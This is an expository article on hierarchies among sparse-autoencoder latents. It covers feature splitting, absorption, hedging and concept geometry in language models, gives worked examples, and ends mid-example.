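# Hierarchies among sparse-autoencoder features

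## What are sparse-autoencoder features, and when is one broader than another?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to break down the internal activations of a larger one, such as a language or vision model, into a long list of units. Many of these units respond to something a person can name, such as Arabic text or the Golden Gate Bridge. Some also seem to be broader or narrower versions of others. For example, one unit responds to all animals, another to dogs, and another only to corgis. Whether these form a hierarchy depends on what the units are and what "broader" means.

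### Activation vectors, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for that token, called the activation vector. A vision model computes similar lists for an image or for patches of one. We can picture an activation vector as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

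Interpreting the list one entry at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) had already argued for interpreting directions in the space instead, each of which may involve many entries at once. On this view, a feature of the input has its own direction, and features combine by addition. If two features with directions w₁ and w₂ are present with strengths s₁ and s₂, the vector is s₁w₁ + s₂w₂. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen".

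A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles, so a network can store more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, with each feature absent four times out of five, it stored four features in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

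This packing of more features than dimensions is called superposition. One active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours, and this interference is tolerable only while few features are active together. Elhage and colleagues studied tiny networks with synthetic data, and said they did not know how much of what they found carries over to real models.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

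If real models do use superposition, then each activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a large set. The researcher doesn't know the set or which of its directions make up each vector, so an SAE estimates both.

Take an activation vector x with n entries, and an SAE with m units, where m is usually much larger than n. The units are called latents, and m is the dictionary width. The encoder subtracts a fixed offset b from x, multiplies by a matrix E, adds a bias c, and sets every negative result to zero (the function that does this last step is ReLU):

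z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

The result z is the sparse code, a list of m numbers of which most should be zero. Row i of E is the encoder direction of latent i, and with the bias it decides when that latent fires and how strongly. The decoder then rebuilds the vector by adding up one direction per active latent:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i. Training adjusts the matrices and biases to reduce the reconstruction loss ‖x − x̂‖², the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one.

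That loss alone does little to determine the code, because with more latents than dimensions, infinitely many codes can rebuild the same vector, and most of them are meaningless. Requiring the code to be sparse narrows the choice, and there are two common ways to do this. The older one adds an L1 penalty, λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ), to the loss, so a latent stays off unless it improves the reconstruction by more than it adds to the penalty. A larger λ gives a sparser code. The penalty also has the unwanted effect of pulling the value of every active latent toward zero, including those that should be large.

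Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the L1 penalty with a TopK rule, which keeps the k largest values in the code and sets the rest to zero. The main loss is then the reconstruction error. Choosing k also directly sets L0, the average number of latents active on one input, whereas with the L1 penalty researchers have to search for the λ that gives the L0 they want. In tests on GPT-family models, TopK reconstructed the vectors more accurately than the L1 version at the same sparsity.

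SAE dictionaries can be very large. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. It took one SAE of width 16k for each of the 26 layers, or 425,984 latents in total. Neither the L1 loss nor the TopK loss has a term for how one latent relates to another, so the latents come out as an unordered list.

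A hierarchy would let a person read a list of latents from the top down, starting at "animal" and expanding "dog" only when dogs matter. It would also help with steering, which means changing a model's output by turning latents up or down. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* that someone working from a flat list has to find and adjust many related latents one by one.

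Reading is currently the better supported of the two uses. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, review two large evaluations in which simple methods beat SAEs at detecting or steering toward a concept chosen in advance. In one of them, covering 113 classification tasks on Gemma-2-9B, a classifier using SAE latents did no better than one using the raw activation vectors. Peng and colleagues think SAEs are most useful for finding concepts that nobody had specified beforehand, and a map of the list would help most with that task.

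### Features, latents and concepts

Writers on SAEs use "feature" sometimes for a unit of the SAE and sometimes for whatever the unit is supposed to detect. These don't always match, and a hierarchy can exist among the units but not among the things they are supposed to detect, or the reverse.

A latent is a part of the SAE. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function that gives its activation on each input, paired with a decoder direction. A feature is a property of the input that the model itself represents, and a latent may capture it well, badly or not at all. A concept is a property as people name it, such as "dog". Peng and colleagues define concepts by descriptions in ordinary language, and researchers compare latents against those descriptions.

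Of the three, "feature" is the hardest to define. Elhage and colleagues tentatively define features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admit that this is slightly circular. They also consider two other definitions. If any function of the input were a feature, a mixture of "cat" and "car" would count as much as "cat" does. If only properties that humans understand were features, the word would exclude a chemical structure that a protein-folding model had discovered and no chemist yet recognised. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether networks are in any deep sense composed of features, or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

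Latents and features also don't correspond one to one. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model a feature as potentially occupying a subspace of several dimensions, which an SAE may use many latents to represent. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two latents from different SAEs can have the same decoder direction but never fire together, or fire in exact proportion to each other but have orthogonal decoder directions. Anyone who calls one latent broader than another therefore has to say whether they are comparing decoder directions or firings.

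There are therefore three questions about hierarchy, one each for concepts, features and latents. The first is whether one concept is broader than another, which a researcher can look up in a reference work without using a neural network. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026), for example, adopts the graph of WordNet, a database of English that links specific words to more general ones. The second is whether a model that represents something as a corgi thereby also represents it as a dog. The third is whether one latent fires whenever another does, and it is the only one that a researcher can answer just by running the SAE and counting.

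The answers can differ. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes an SAE in which the latent for words starting with S does not activate on "short", even though Gemma-2-2B can spell the word, because a narrower latent activates instead. The paper calls this failure feature absorption.

### Broader means a larger set of inputs

Concepts, features and latents each pick out a set of inputs. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) base their whole account on this in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They treat a concept as the set of examples to which it applies, and a latent as the set of inputs on which its activation is above zero. In practice, people already interpret a latent by looking at the examples that activate it.

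A parent P is broader than a child C when P contains every input in C and at least one other. For example, "dog" is broader than "corgi" because every input that shows a corgi also shows a dog, but many inputs show only other dogs. Chanin and colleagues define parent and child by the same implication, that the parent must fire whenever the child fires.

Real latents are noisy, so researchers measure how often the implication holds. Activation coverage is the share of the child's firings on which the parent also fires. Suppose a corgi latent fires on 200 tokens, and a dog latent fires on 5,000 tokens, including 190 of those 200. The dog latent's coverage of the corgi latent is 95%, while the corgi latent's coverage of the dog latent is under 4%. The difference between the two matters as much as the high number, because two latents that fire on nearly the same inputs have high coverage of each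 other, and neither is the parent.

Strict inclusion cannot form a cycle. If "corgi" lies inside "dog" and "dog" inside "animal", then "animal" cannot lie inside "corgi". Drawing an arrow from every parent to every child therefore produces a directed acyclic graph, in which no path along the arrows leads back to its start. Grandien and colleagues delete redundant arrows, such as the one from "animal" to "corgi", which the path through "dog" already implies.

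A feature can have more than one parent, so the graph need not be a tree. For example, "corgi" lies inside both "dog" and "Welsh breed", since both breeds of corgi come from Wales. Neither parent contains the other, because "Welsh breed" includes ponies and sheep but excludes most dogs. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, where tokens beginning with a prefix such as "tw" tended to fall inside both the SAE's set for T and its set for W. A tree would have to drop one of the two parents, even though both inclusions are real.

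Unlike exact inclusion, coverage below 100% is not transitive. Suppose, in the example above, that an animal latent fires on everything the dog latent fires on except the 190 corgi tokens. The animal latent covers 96% of the dog latent's firings, and the dog latent covers 95% of the corgi latent's. Yet the animal latent covers at most 5% of the corgi latent's firings, the ten tokens that the dog latent missed. A graph built from pairs of latents can therefore show a path from "animal" to "corgi" even though those two latents hardly ever fire together.

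### Four relations that produce inclusion

One set can lie inside another for different reasons, and the containment alone does not show which reason applies. Builders of semantic networks, earlier AI systems that stored knowledge as links between terms, met the same ambiguity in their "is-a" links. Brachman (1983), in *What is-a is and isn't*, catalogued the different meanings of such a link and recommended breaking it into its components. Among SAE latents, at least four relations can produce the same pattern of firings.

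The simplest relation between a broader and a narrower concept is that of kind and subkind. A corgi is a kind of dog, and a dog is a kind of animal. These relations follow from what the words mean, so they hold in any corpus. They can still fail between latents if a latent tracks the word rather than the animal. Corgi is also a brand of toy car, so a latent that fired on the string "corgi" would fire on mentions of the cars, where a dog latent should not.

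A feature for a part can also be narrower than a feature for the whole, even though the part is not a kind of the whole. Grandien and colleagues, for example, count "tennis racket" as a child of "tennis". Most pictures with a tennis racket in them are pictures of tennis, just as a picture of a corgi's muzzle is a picture of a corgi. The implication is looser than for kinds, since a racket can hang in a shop window and, as they note, one can be sure of seeing a racket without knowing whether it is for tennis or squash. A single parent can have both kinds and parts as children. In an SAE that Grandien and colleagues trained on CLIP, an image model that learned from captions, the children of "chicken" were roosters, hens and eggs.

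Anything that fits a conjunction also fits each of its conjuncts. Every red triangle is both red and a triangle, so a latent for red triangles has two parents. Training for sparsity encourages such latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, needs two active latents for every coloured shape. An SAE with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one, so its code is sparser even though it represents no additional colours or shapes.

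They also looked for conjunctions in trained SAEs, chiefly for GPT-2 small, by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE decomposed a latent for Einstein into pieces including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". In a conjunction such as "red triangle", the property added to red can also occur without red, since some triangles are not red. No such independent property can be added to red to make scarlet, and philosophers call scarlet's relation to red "determination".

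Containment can also be merely statistical, when one set lies inside another only because of the data or the size of the sets. For example, if a collection of news stories mentioned corgis only in connection with the British royal family, "corgi" would lie inside "royalty". Adding a few articles from a dog breeders' magazine would remove this containment.

A latent can also cover most of another latent's firings simply because it fires often. A latent that fires on 95% of all tokens will cover about 95% of the firings of any unrelated latent. Such latents cannot simply be discarded as noise, because Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that many latents fire very often and that these often reflect something meaningful in the model. Coverage is therefore evidence of a relation only to the extent that it exceeds the parent's overall firing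 rate.

This problem is large in practice. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Zhang and colleagues matched each latent with the smallest other latent that contained at least 70% of its tokens. When the containing latent fired on under 1% of tokens, 70% of the pairs passed a held-out test as a narrower and a broader term, such as Reuters and CNN under news media. But for 87% of the contained latents, the containing latent was wider than that 1% limit. They also trained SAEs on synthetic points in a plane, in overlapping clusters whose labels had no parent-child relationships. Inclusion was still lopsided, with the regions that the SAEs assigned to inner clusters covering 92–95% of the neighbouring cluster further out, compared with 70–73% in the other direction. They attributed the difference to the geometry of the encoder.

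## What happens to a broad feature as the dictionary grows?

The dictionary width, which researchers choose before training an SAE, affects how the SAE represents a broad feature. A wider dictionary has room for more specific latents, which can take over inputs on which a broader latent would otherwise fire. Depending on the width, a broad feature may have its own latent, a latent that fails to fire on some relevant inputs for no obvious reason, or only several narrow latents. In a very narrow dictionary, its latent may also contain pieces of other features.

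### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents on the same one-layer language model. Similar latents formed clusters, and the clusters grew with dictionary size. The smallest dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. The middle one had three and the largest had many more, a pattern they called feature splitting.

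Bricken and colleagues examined the base64 split in detail. The single latent in the smallest dictionary seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string, and the three latents in the middle dictionary together fired on about the same tokens. One of the three preferred letters and another preferred digits. These two promoted nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit latent promoted digits much less. Bricken and colleagues attributed this to the tokenizer, which joins adjacent digits into one token, so a second digit never follows a single-digit token.

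The third latent had no obvious rule at first. It responded strongly to a token that encodes six spaces in a row, which led Bricken and colleagues to decode the strings. Once decoded, the strings that activated it most contained stretches of readable text, while the top examples for the other two latents did not. They had not expected a one-layer model to distinguish the two kinds of string. The three latents divide base64 in two ways, by the character in the current token and by what the string encodes, so they are not siblings in the way that "dog" and "cat" are.

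The smallest dictionary had three latents for tokens in technical writing. The larger ones had separate latents for machine learning, for abstract algebra and topology, and for gravitation and field theory, and they also separated "the" from "a". When Bricken and colleagues linked latents that fired on similar tokens, they found that some latents split from one dictionary size to the next and others merged, so the links did not form a tree. The more specialized latents also had more specific effects on the model's output. A broad latent for "the" in mathematical prose promoted words such as "denominator" and "theorem", while a latent for "the" in machine-learning text promoted "dataset" and "classifier".

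The effect of a split on a hierarchy depends on whether the model itself has the broad feature. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of features, many of them in tight clusters with similar directions. A small dictionary covers each cluster with a single broader latent. On this account, the broad latent is only a summary, and a wider dictionary loses nothing by replacing it with the features it summarised. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a potentially more harmful split, in which a latent for punctuation marks is replaced by latents for commas, periods and question marks. No latent for punctuation in general remains, although the model may act on that category rather than on the individual marks.

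Both accounts predict the same latents, so counting latents cannot show which account is right. In both, the parent is in the narrower dictionary and its children are in the wider one, so someone who has only the wider dictionary will find the children without their parent.

### Why sparsity favours gaps in the parent

In feature absorption, the broad latent remains in the dictionary but fails to fire on some of its instances, because a narrower latent fires on them instead. A small example shows why this follows from the training objective, even though it can look like a failure of training.

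Let p and c be orthogonal directions of length 1, where p stands for a parent feature such as "animal" and c for a child such as "dog". Suppose the parent is present on 20% of tokens and the child on 5%, always together with the parent. If we ignore all other features, there are only three possible activation vectors. An SAE with two latents can encode them in two ways:

| Activation vector | Share of tokens | Faithful code | Absorbing code |
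|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | no latent | no latent |
| p | 15% | parent latent | parent latent |
| p + c | 5% | parent and child latents | child latent only |
| **Average L0** | | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| **Average L1 cost** | | 0.25 | 0.22 |

In the faithful code, each latent writes its own direction. The parent latent fires on 20% of tokens and the child latent on 5%, so the average L0 is 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. In the absorbing code, the child latent writes both directions, and the parent latent does not fire when the child does. The parent latent therefore fires on only 15% of tokens and the child latent still fires on 5%, so the average L0 falls to 0.20. Both codes reconstruct every vector exactly, so the reconstruction loss does not favor the faithful one.

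The L1 penalty, which sums the latents' activations, falls too. Standard SAEs keep every decoder direction at length 1, because otherwise an SAE could shrink the penalty by using smaller activations and longer directions. The vector p + c has length √2, so a child latent with decoder direction (p + c)/√2 has to fire at √2, or about 1.41, to rebuild it. The average penalty is 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 1.41, or about 0.22, compared with 0.25 for the faithful code.

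An ordinary encoder can produce this pattern. If the parent latent's encoder direction is p − c, its activation is 1 on p and 1 − 1 = 0 on p + c. A child latent with an encoder direction along c fires only when the child is present. The parent latent therefore detects "animal but not dog", although its decoder direction is still exactly "animal".

Chanin and colleagues prove that training can reach this arrangement gradually. They give the parent latent the encoder direction p − δc and the child latent the decoder direction c + δp, where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). On p + c, the parent latent then fires at 1 − δ and the child latent supplies the missing δp, so the reconstruction is exact at every δ. With the frequencies above, the L1 penalty in their proof is 0.25 − 0.05δ. It ends at 0.20 rather than 0.22 because they leave the length of the decoder directions free.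 If we fix the length at 1, the penalty still falls continuously from δ = 0 to δ = 1. Gradient descent changes weights in small steps, and every step toward absorption lowers the loss.

The L0 saving equals the child's frequency, 5% here, however common the parent is. If "animal" had four such children that never overlapped and together made up all its instances, absorbing all four would leave the parent latent with nothing to fire on, and "animal" would be completely split.

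Absorption also makes the test for a hierarchy among latents fail. The parent latent's activation coverage of the child latent is 100% under the faithful code but zero under the absorbing code, although the features and the data are the same. Absorption is most advantageous when the child feature never occurs without the parent feature, which is also when the hierarchy among the features is clearest.

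The proof compares codes along a single path and assumes that features are orthogonal and always equally strong. Chanin and colleagues therefore also trained SAEs on synthetic data. The data had four features in 50 dimensions, one present 25% of the time and the others 5% each, and each SAE had four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one of the rarer features could occur only with the common one, the SAE learned the absorbing code for that pair and still recovered the other two.

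Under less idealized conditions, the parent latent fired more weakly but did not always stop firing. When the strength of the parent feature varied, a child latent that wrote both directions in a fixed ratio could no longer fit every vector, and the parent latent made up the difference. The parent latent fired at 0.22 when both features had strength 1.0, and did not fire when the parent feature was at 0.75. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. They also found it when the child feature occurred without the parent feature 5% of the time. The parent latent then fired at 0.67 when both features were present, compared with 1.00 when the parent feature was alone.

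SAEs with a TopK rule have no sparsity penalty for absorption to reduce, but they limit how many latents can be active, and absorption frees one for use elsewhere. Chanin and colleagues found clear absorption in a version that applies the limit across a whole batch of inputs. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use "absorption" differently, to mean the collapse of several children into one shared direction, and calculate how strong the sparsity penalty must be for this collapse to lower the total loss.

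### The first-letter experiment

Testing for absorption in a real language model requires a broad concept that the model demonstrably uses and for which the right answer is certain on every token. Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a word. They gave the model a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and then an unsolved one, such as "dog has the first letter:". They recorded the activation vector at the token for "dog", before the model had to answer. Most of their tests used Gemma-2-2B and SAEs of width 16k and 65k from Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for that model.

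They first trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the tokens and kept the rest for testing. They then looked for the latent whose encoder direction was closest to each probe's direction. Usually one latent, or at most a couple, stood out. Many of these looked like clean first-letter detectors, but none of the SAEs classified first letters as well as the probes did. SAEs with low L0 tended to have latents that were usually right when they fired but missed many words. With high L0, the latents missed fewer words but fired more often on words that didn't start with the letter.

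Misses alone don't show absorption, since a latent could miss words because its firing threshold is too high. Chanin and colleagues therefore examined the word "short" in a layer 3 SAE with width 16k and L0 59. Latent 6510 is that SAE's latent for S, but latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires on the word instead.

The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe (1 means the same direction, 0 means orthogonal), about a fifth of the similarity for latent 6510, the main latent. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on the S words that activate it, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction.

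To find out whether the model uses this contribution, they set one latent at a time to zero and measured how far the score for the correct letter fell, relative to the average score of the other letters. Removing latent 1085 had an effect of more than 6, while every other latent's effect was well below 0.5. When they removed only the S direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test, the large effect disappeared. The model was getting the information that "short" starts with S from that small component, as it would in the absorbing code.

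The figure of 0.12 also shows why absorption can add so little to the L1 penalty. If the probe direction stands for the parent, everything else that latent 1085 writes is about eight times as strong as its S component. When two orthogonal parts differ that much in length, adding the shorter one barely increases the total length. For example, with lengths of 8.3 and 1, two separate latents would have a combined L1 penalty of 9.3, while one latent that writes both would have a penalty of about 8.4. Including the S direction in that latent adds less than a tenth of the penalty that a separate S latent would add.

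Chanin and colleagues next built a metric from this case. They first had to allow for harmless splits, such as the one for the letter L in one SAE, which had one latent for words in lower case and another for capitals. They trained classifiers on one latent, then two, and so on, and computed each classifier's F1 score, which combines missed words and false alarms in one number. They treated an additional latent as part of a split if it raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. For L, the second latent raised it by about 0.08.

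After identifying the main latents for each letter, they collected the tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the main latents activated. They then estimated the effect of removing each of the other latents. A token counted as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect had a cosine similarity with the probe above 0.025 and an effect at least 1.0 larger than the runner-up's. The absorption rate is the fraction of correctly classified tokens that were absorbed. They chose the thresholds by inspecting the data, and they report that any minimum lead over the runner-up between 0.5 and 3.0 would have worked as well.

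They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including SAEs they trained with an L1 penalty on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK SAEs for the Llama model. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, the rate was higher in wider dictionaries and at lower L0. It varied widely between letters, with no obvious pattern across layers. The effect of width fits the derivation, since an SAE with no latent for "short" can't absorb the S direction into that latent.

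Researchers usually interpret a latent by looking at the inputs that activate it most, which would not reveal any of this. For latent 6510, they would see words that start with S, and nothing in the list would show that "short" is missing. The gaps also matter for steering. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter in the model's answer by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on the latent for another. This worked completely for some tokens and not at all for others. Absorption would explain at least some of that unevenness, because switching off latent 6510 cannot remove the S information that latent 1085 adds.

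The rates are probably too low. The method counts a case only when the main latents are completely inactive and a single other latent dominates, so it misses partial absorption and absorption spread across several latents. It also stops at layer 17, because by about layer 18 Gemma-2-2B has moved the first-letter information from the word to the position where it will answer, and changing the latents at the word no longer has any effect.

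It is unclear how far results from spelling apply to other hierarchies. The derivation requires only that the child feature strictly imply the parent, and the word "short" always starts with S, just as a corgi is always a dog. But a latent for a single word is an unusually narrow child, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often a "dog" latent fails to fire on corgis. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the first-letter test to families of concepts in GPT-2. It uses its own criterion for full absorption, which requires the main latents to be inactive and another latent to account for at least 40% of the activation vector's component along the probe direction.

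### Scoring absorption by degree

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight tests for comparing SAEs, adapts the first-letter experiment to also count partial absorption and work at every layer. It drops the step of removing latents and measures only how much each latent contributes to the probe direction.

Let p now be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. If latent i fires at zᵢ and has decoder direction dᵢ, it contributes zᵢ(dᵢ · p) along p. Let M be the total contribution of the main latents for the letter, and A the total from the other latents that contribute positively. If the probe classifies the token correctly and M is smaller than the activation vector's own component along p, the score is

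A / (A + M)

Otherwise the score is 0. The benchmark averages the score over all test tokens that the probe classified correctly and reports 1 minus the average, so higher is better.

Suppose a token's activation vector has a component of 10 along p, of which the main latents supply 6 and other latents supply 3. The score is 3/9, or 0.33. Chanin and colleagues' original method would have recorded no absorption there, because the main latents were active.

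The formula can also give the maximum score when no absorption has occurred. Three limits can restrict which latents count as absorbing: a minimum cosine similarity with the probe, a minimum share of the activation vector's component along p, and a maximum number of latents. The default values of −1, 0 and the full dictionary size make all three ineffective. If the main latents are inactive, M is 0 and the score is 1, however small A is. A word that the main latents missed would therefore score the same as "short", as long as some other latent overlapped slightly with the probe. The original method gives better evidence that absorption has occurred, while the benchmark's version is more useful for comparing many SAEs.

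Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types, with widths of 4k, 16k and 65k, on Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. On Gemma, absorption worsened with width in every type, though only slightly in the Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested subsets of its latents to reconstruct the input on their own. Absorption fell as L0 rose. Both trends match the original experiment. Results on Pythia-160M looked substantially different, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such a small model represents spelling too weakly for the test.

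The agreement is not fully independent, because David Chanin, first author of the original paper, also helped implement the benchmark's absorption test. The test has also had less scrutiny than others in the suite. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the suite's measures and found that most could not reliably rank similar SAEs, because scores varied much more between training runs than between designs. He left out the absorption score because it diagnoses one specific failure rather than general quality. The trends across widths are probably reliable, but a small difference in score between two similar SAEs may be noise.

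### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

With too few latents, the reconstruction loss itself distorts the parent feature, so narrowing the dictionary may not be a remedy even if wide dictionaries cause absorption.

If the SAE had only one latent for the same parent and child as before, that latent would ideally represent the parent and ignore the child. Its direction would be p, and the reconstruction would miss c on the 5% of tokens with both features. The squared error on those tokens would be 1, so the average error would be 0.05.

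Now tilt the latent's direction away from p toward c by an angle θ, in both the encoder and the decoder. Tokens with only the parent come out slightly worse, with an error of sin²θ. Tokens with both features come out better, with an error of 1 − sin 2θ. The average error is

0.15 sin²θ + 0.05 (1 − sin 2θ)

For small angles, the first term grows with the square of θ while the second falls in proportion to θ, so some tilt always lowers the error, however rare the child is. The error is lowest where tan 2θ = 2/3, at about 17 degrees. It is about 0.035 there, roughly 30% lower than for the clean latent. The best single direction is roughly 0.96p + 0.29c, the parent with part of the child mixed in.

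Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named this effect in *Feature Hedging*. They trained an SAE with a single latent on a parent present 25% of the time and a child present 5% of the time. The child's share of the latent was about a quarter of the parent's in both the encoder and the decoder. The calculation above gives 0.24 for those frequencies. A stronger sparsity penalty did not help, because the child never occurs without the parent, so the mixed latent fires on the same tokens as a clean one would.

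Unlike absorption, hedging requires only a correlation between features. When the child could occur alone but was more likely to occur with the other feature, the latent again picked up a positive share of the child, although a strong enough penalty removed it. When the two features tended not to occur together, the latent picked up a negative share, and the penalty made no difference. When they were independent, the latent picked up none of the untracked child, which went into the fixed offset b that the SAE adds to every reconstruction.

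Measuring hedging in a language model is harder, because nobody knows which features an SAE lacks. In the hedging paper, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and trained it further. For comparison, they trained an unextended copy on the same data. If an old latent's decoder direction had included part of a feature that now has its own latent, it should shift along the new latent's direction. They measured the average shift along the new latents' directions and subtracted the shift along random directions.

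In SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with widths from 128 to 65,536, hedging was much higher in the narrow dictionaries, especially at 4,096 latents and below, but was still above zero at the largest width. L0 and the choice of layer mattered much less than width. When a single latent was added to a dictionary of 8,192 in one test, it came to fire on links to CSS files, which set the appearance of a web page. Among the old latents, one for "rel", an HTML attribute used to link CSS files among other things, lost the most of this new direction. The narrower feature had been mixed into the broader one, as in the calculation.

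Absorption and hedging both leave a parent latent that is not quite the parent, but they change different parts of it:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Source in the training loss | pressure for sparsity | reconstruction error |
| Latents available | one for each feature | one for the parent, none for the child |
| Parent latent's encoder direction | parent minus child | parent plus some child |
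| Parent latent's decoder direction | parent | parent plus some child |
| Child latent's decoder direction | child plus parent | no such latent |
| Relation needed between the features | child implies parent | any correlation |
| In a wider dictionary | worse | better |

This asymmetry is why the hedging measurement uses decoder directions. When a child gets its own latent and absorption sets in, the parent latent's encoder direction changes but its decoder direction does not. A shift in the decoder therefore points to hedging. The asymmetry is less reliable for finding absorption in a downloaded SAE. Chanin and colleagues suggested this use in the absorption paper, but warned that an encoder and decoder may differ for other reasons.

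In the two-feature example, the parent has no clean latent at either width, because the SAE hedges with one latent and absorbs with two. A real SAE does both at once, because at any width some features have their own latents and others don't. Among the three widths benchmarked on Gemma-2-2B, absorption was worst at 65k latents, and hedging was still present there.

### Composed latents

A larger dictionary also has room for composed latents, which represent conjunctions such as "red triangle". An SAE may learn one even when the model represents only "red" and "triangle". According to the hedging paper, Till investigated this problem.

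The arithmetic is close to that of absorption. Suppose "red" and "triangle" each occur on 20% of inputs, independently, so both occur on 4%. With one latent for each, the average L0 is 0.40. Now add a third latent that fires only on red triangles and writes both directions, while the other two stay off. The reconstruction is still exact, and the average L0 falls to 0.36, a drop equal to the frequency of the narrower case, as in absorption.

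Unlike absorption, this saving requires an extra latent. In absorption, the latent for "dog" is already in the dictionary and only has to represent "animal" as well. A latent for red triangles takes a place that could have gone to a feature the SAE does not yet cover. This explains why the synthetic SAE with four latents recovered its four independent features perfectly, since it had no fifth latent to use for a combination. A wider dictionary has more latents available for combinations, and the frequent ones bring the largest saving.

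A composed latent affects its parents in the same way as an absorbing one. The "red" latent stops firing on red triangles, and its decoder direction becomes part of the "red triangle" latent's. Those two latents alone therefore show the same pattern as "animal" and "dog". Distinguishing the cases requires checking whether the rest of the narrower latent's decoder direction represents something that ever occurs without the parent. This is true of "triangle", which can occur without "red", but not of "dog", because every dog is an animal.

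## How are broad and narrow concepts arranged in activation space?

The calculations for absorption and hedging assumed that a model represents a dog as "animal" plus an orthogonal direction for whatever "dog" adds. Researchers can test this assumption without training an SAE. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) derived the same arrangement from a definition of what it means for a direction to represent a concept, then looked for it in two language models.

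### From a direction to a vector with a length

Park and colleagues studied the model's last step, which selects the next token. The final layer produces an activation vector ℓ, and the model stores an unembedding vector g(y) for each token y in its vocabulary. The dot product ℓ · g(y) is that token's score. Adding 1 to a token's score multiplies its odds against any other token by e, or about 2.7.

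Under their definition, a direction represents "animal" if adding it to ℓ makes animal words more likely without changing two other kinds of concept: those that can vary independently of "animal", such as whether the text is in French or English, and those subordinate to it, such as whether the animal is a mammal or a bird. A direction that also favoured mammals over birds would represent a mixture of "animal" and "mammal".

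This definition also gives the concept a length. Adding a vector v to ℓ changes the gap between the scores of two tokens by v · (g(y₁) − g(y₀)). If v represents "animal", adding it must not change the gap between "dog" and "cat", so the two words must have the same dot product with v. The same holds for any two animal words, and for any two non-animal words. With a suitable choice of origin, every non-animal word has a dot product of zero with the "animal" direction, and every animal word has the same positive value. Park and colleagues use that value as the length of the "animal" vector. Subtracting one concept from another would be meaningless without these lengths.

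Whether two vectors are orthogonal depends on the coordinates, and the model's behaviour doesn't determine which coordinates to use. Stretching the space of unembedding vectors and shrinking the space of activation vectors to match leaves every output score unchanged. Park and colleagues choose coordinates in which independent concepts, such as male versus female and French versus English, are orthogonal. They estimate these coordinates by whitening, which means subtracting the average unembedding vector and rescaling so that the vocabulary's vectors vary equally in every direction.

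### Parents, children and siblings

If adding the "animal" vector must not change the odds of "dog" relative to other animals, then that vector has to be orthogonal to the step from "animal" to "dog". It follows from this central claim that the difference between siblings, such as "dog" and "cat", is orthogonal to their parent, and that successive steps down the hierarchy are orthogonal to each other.

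A small example in three dimensions shows how this works. Let the concept vectors be

animal = (1, 0, 0), dog = (1, 1, 0), cat = (1, 0, 1)

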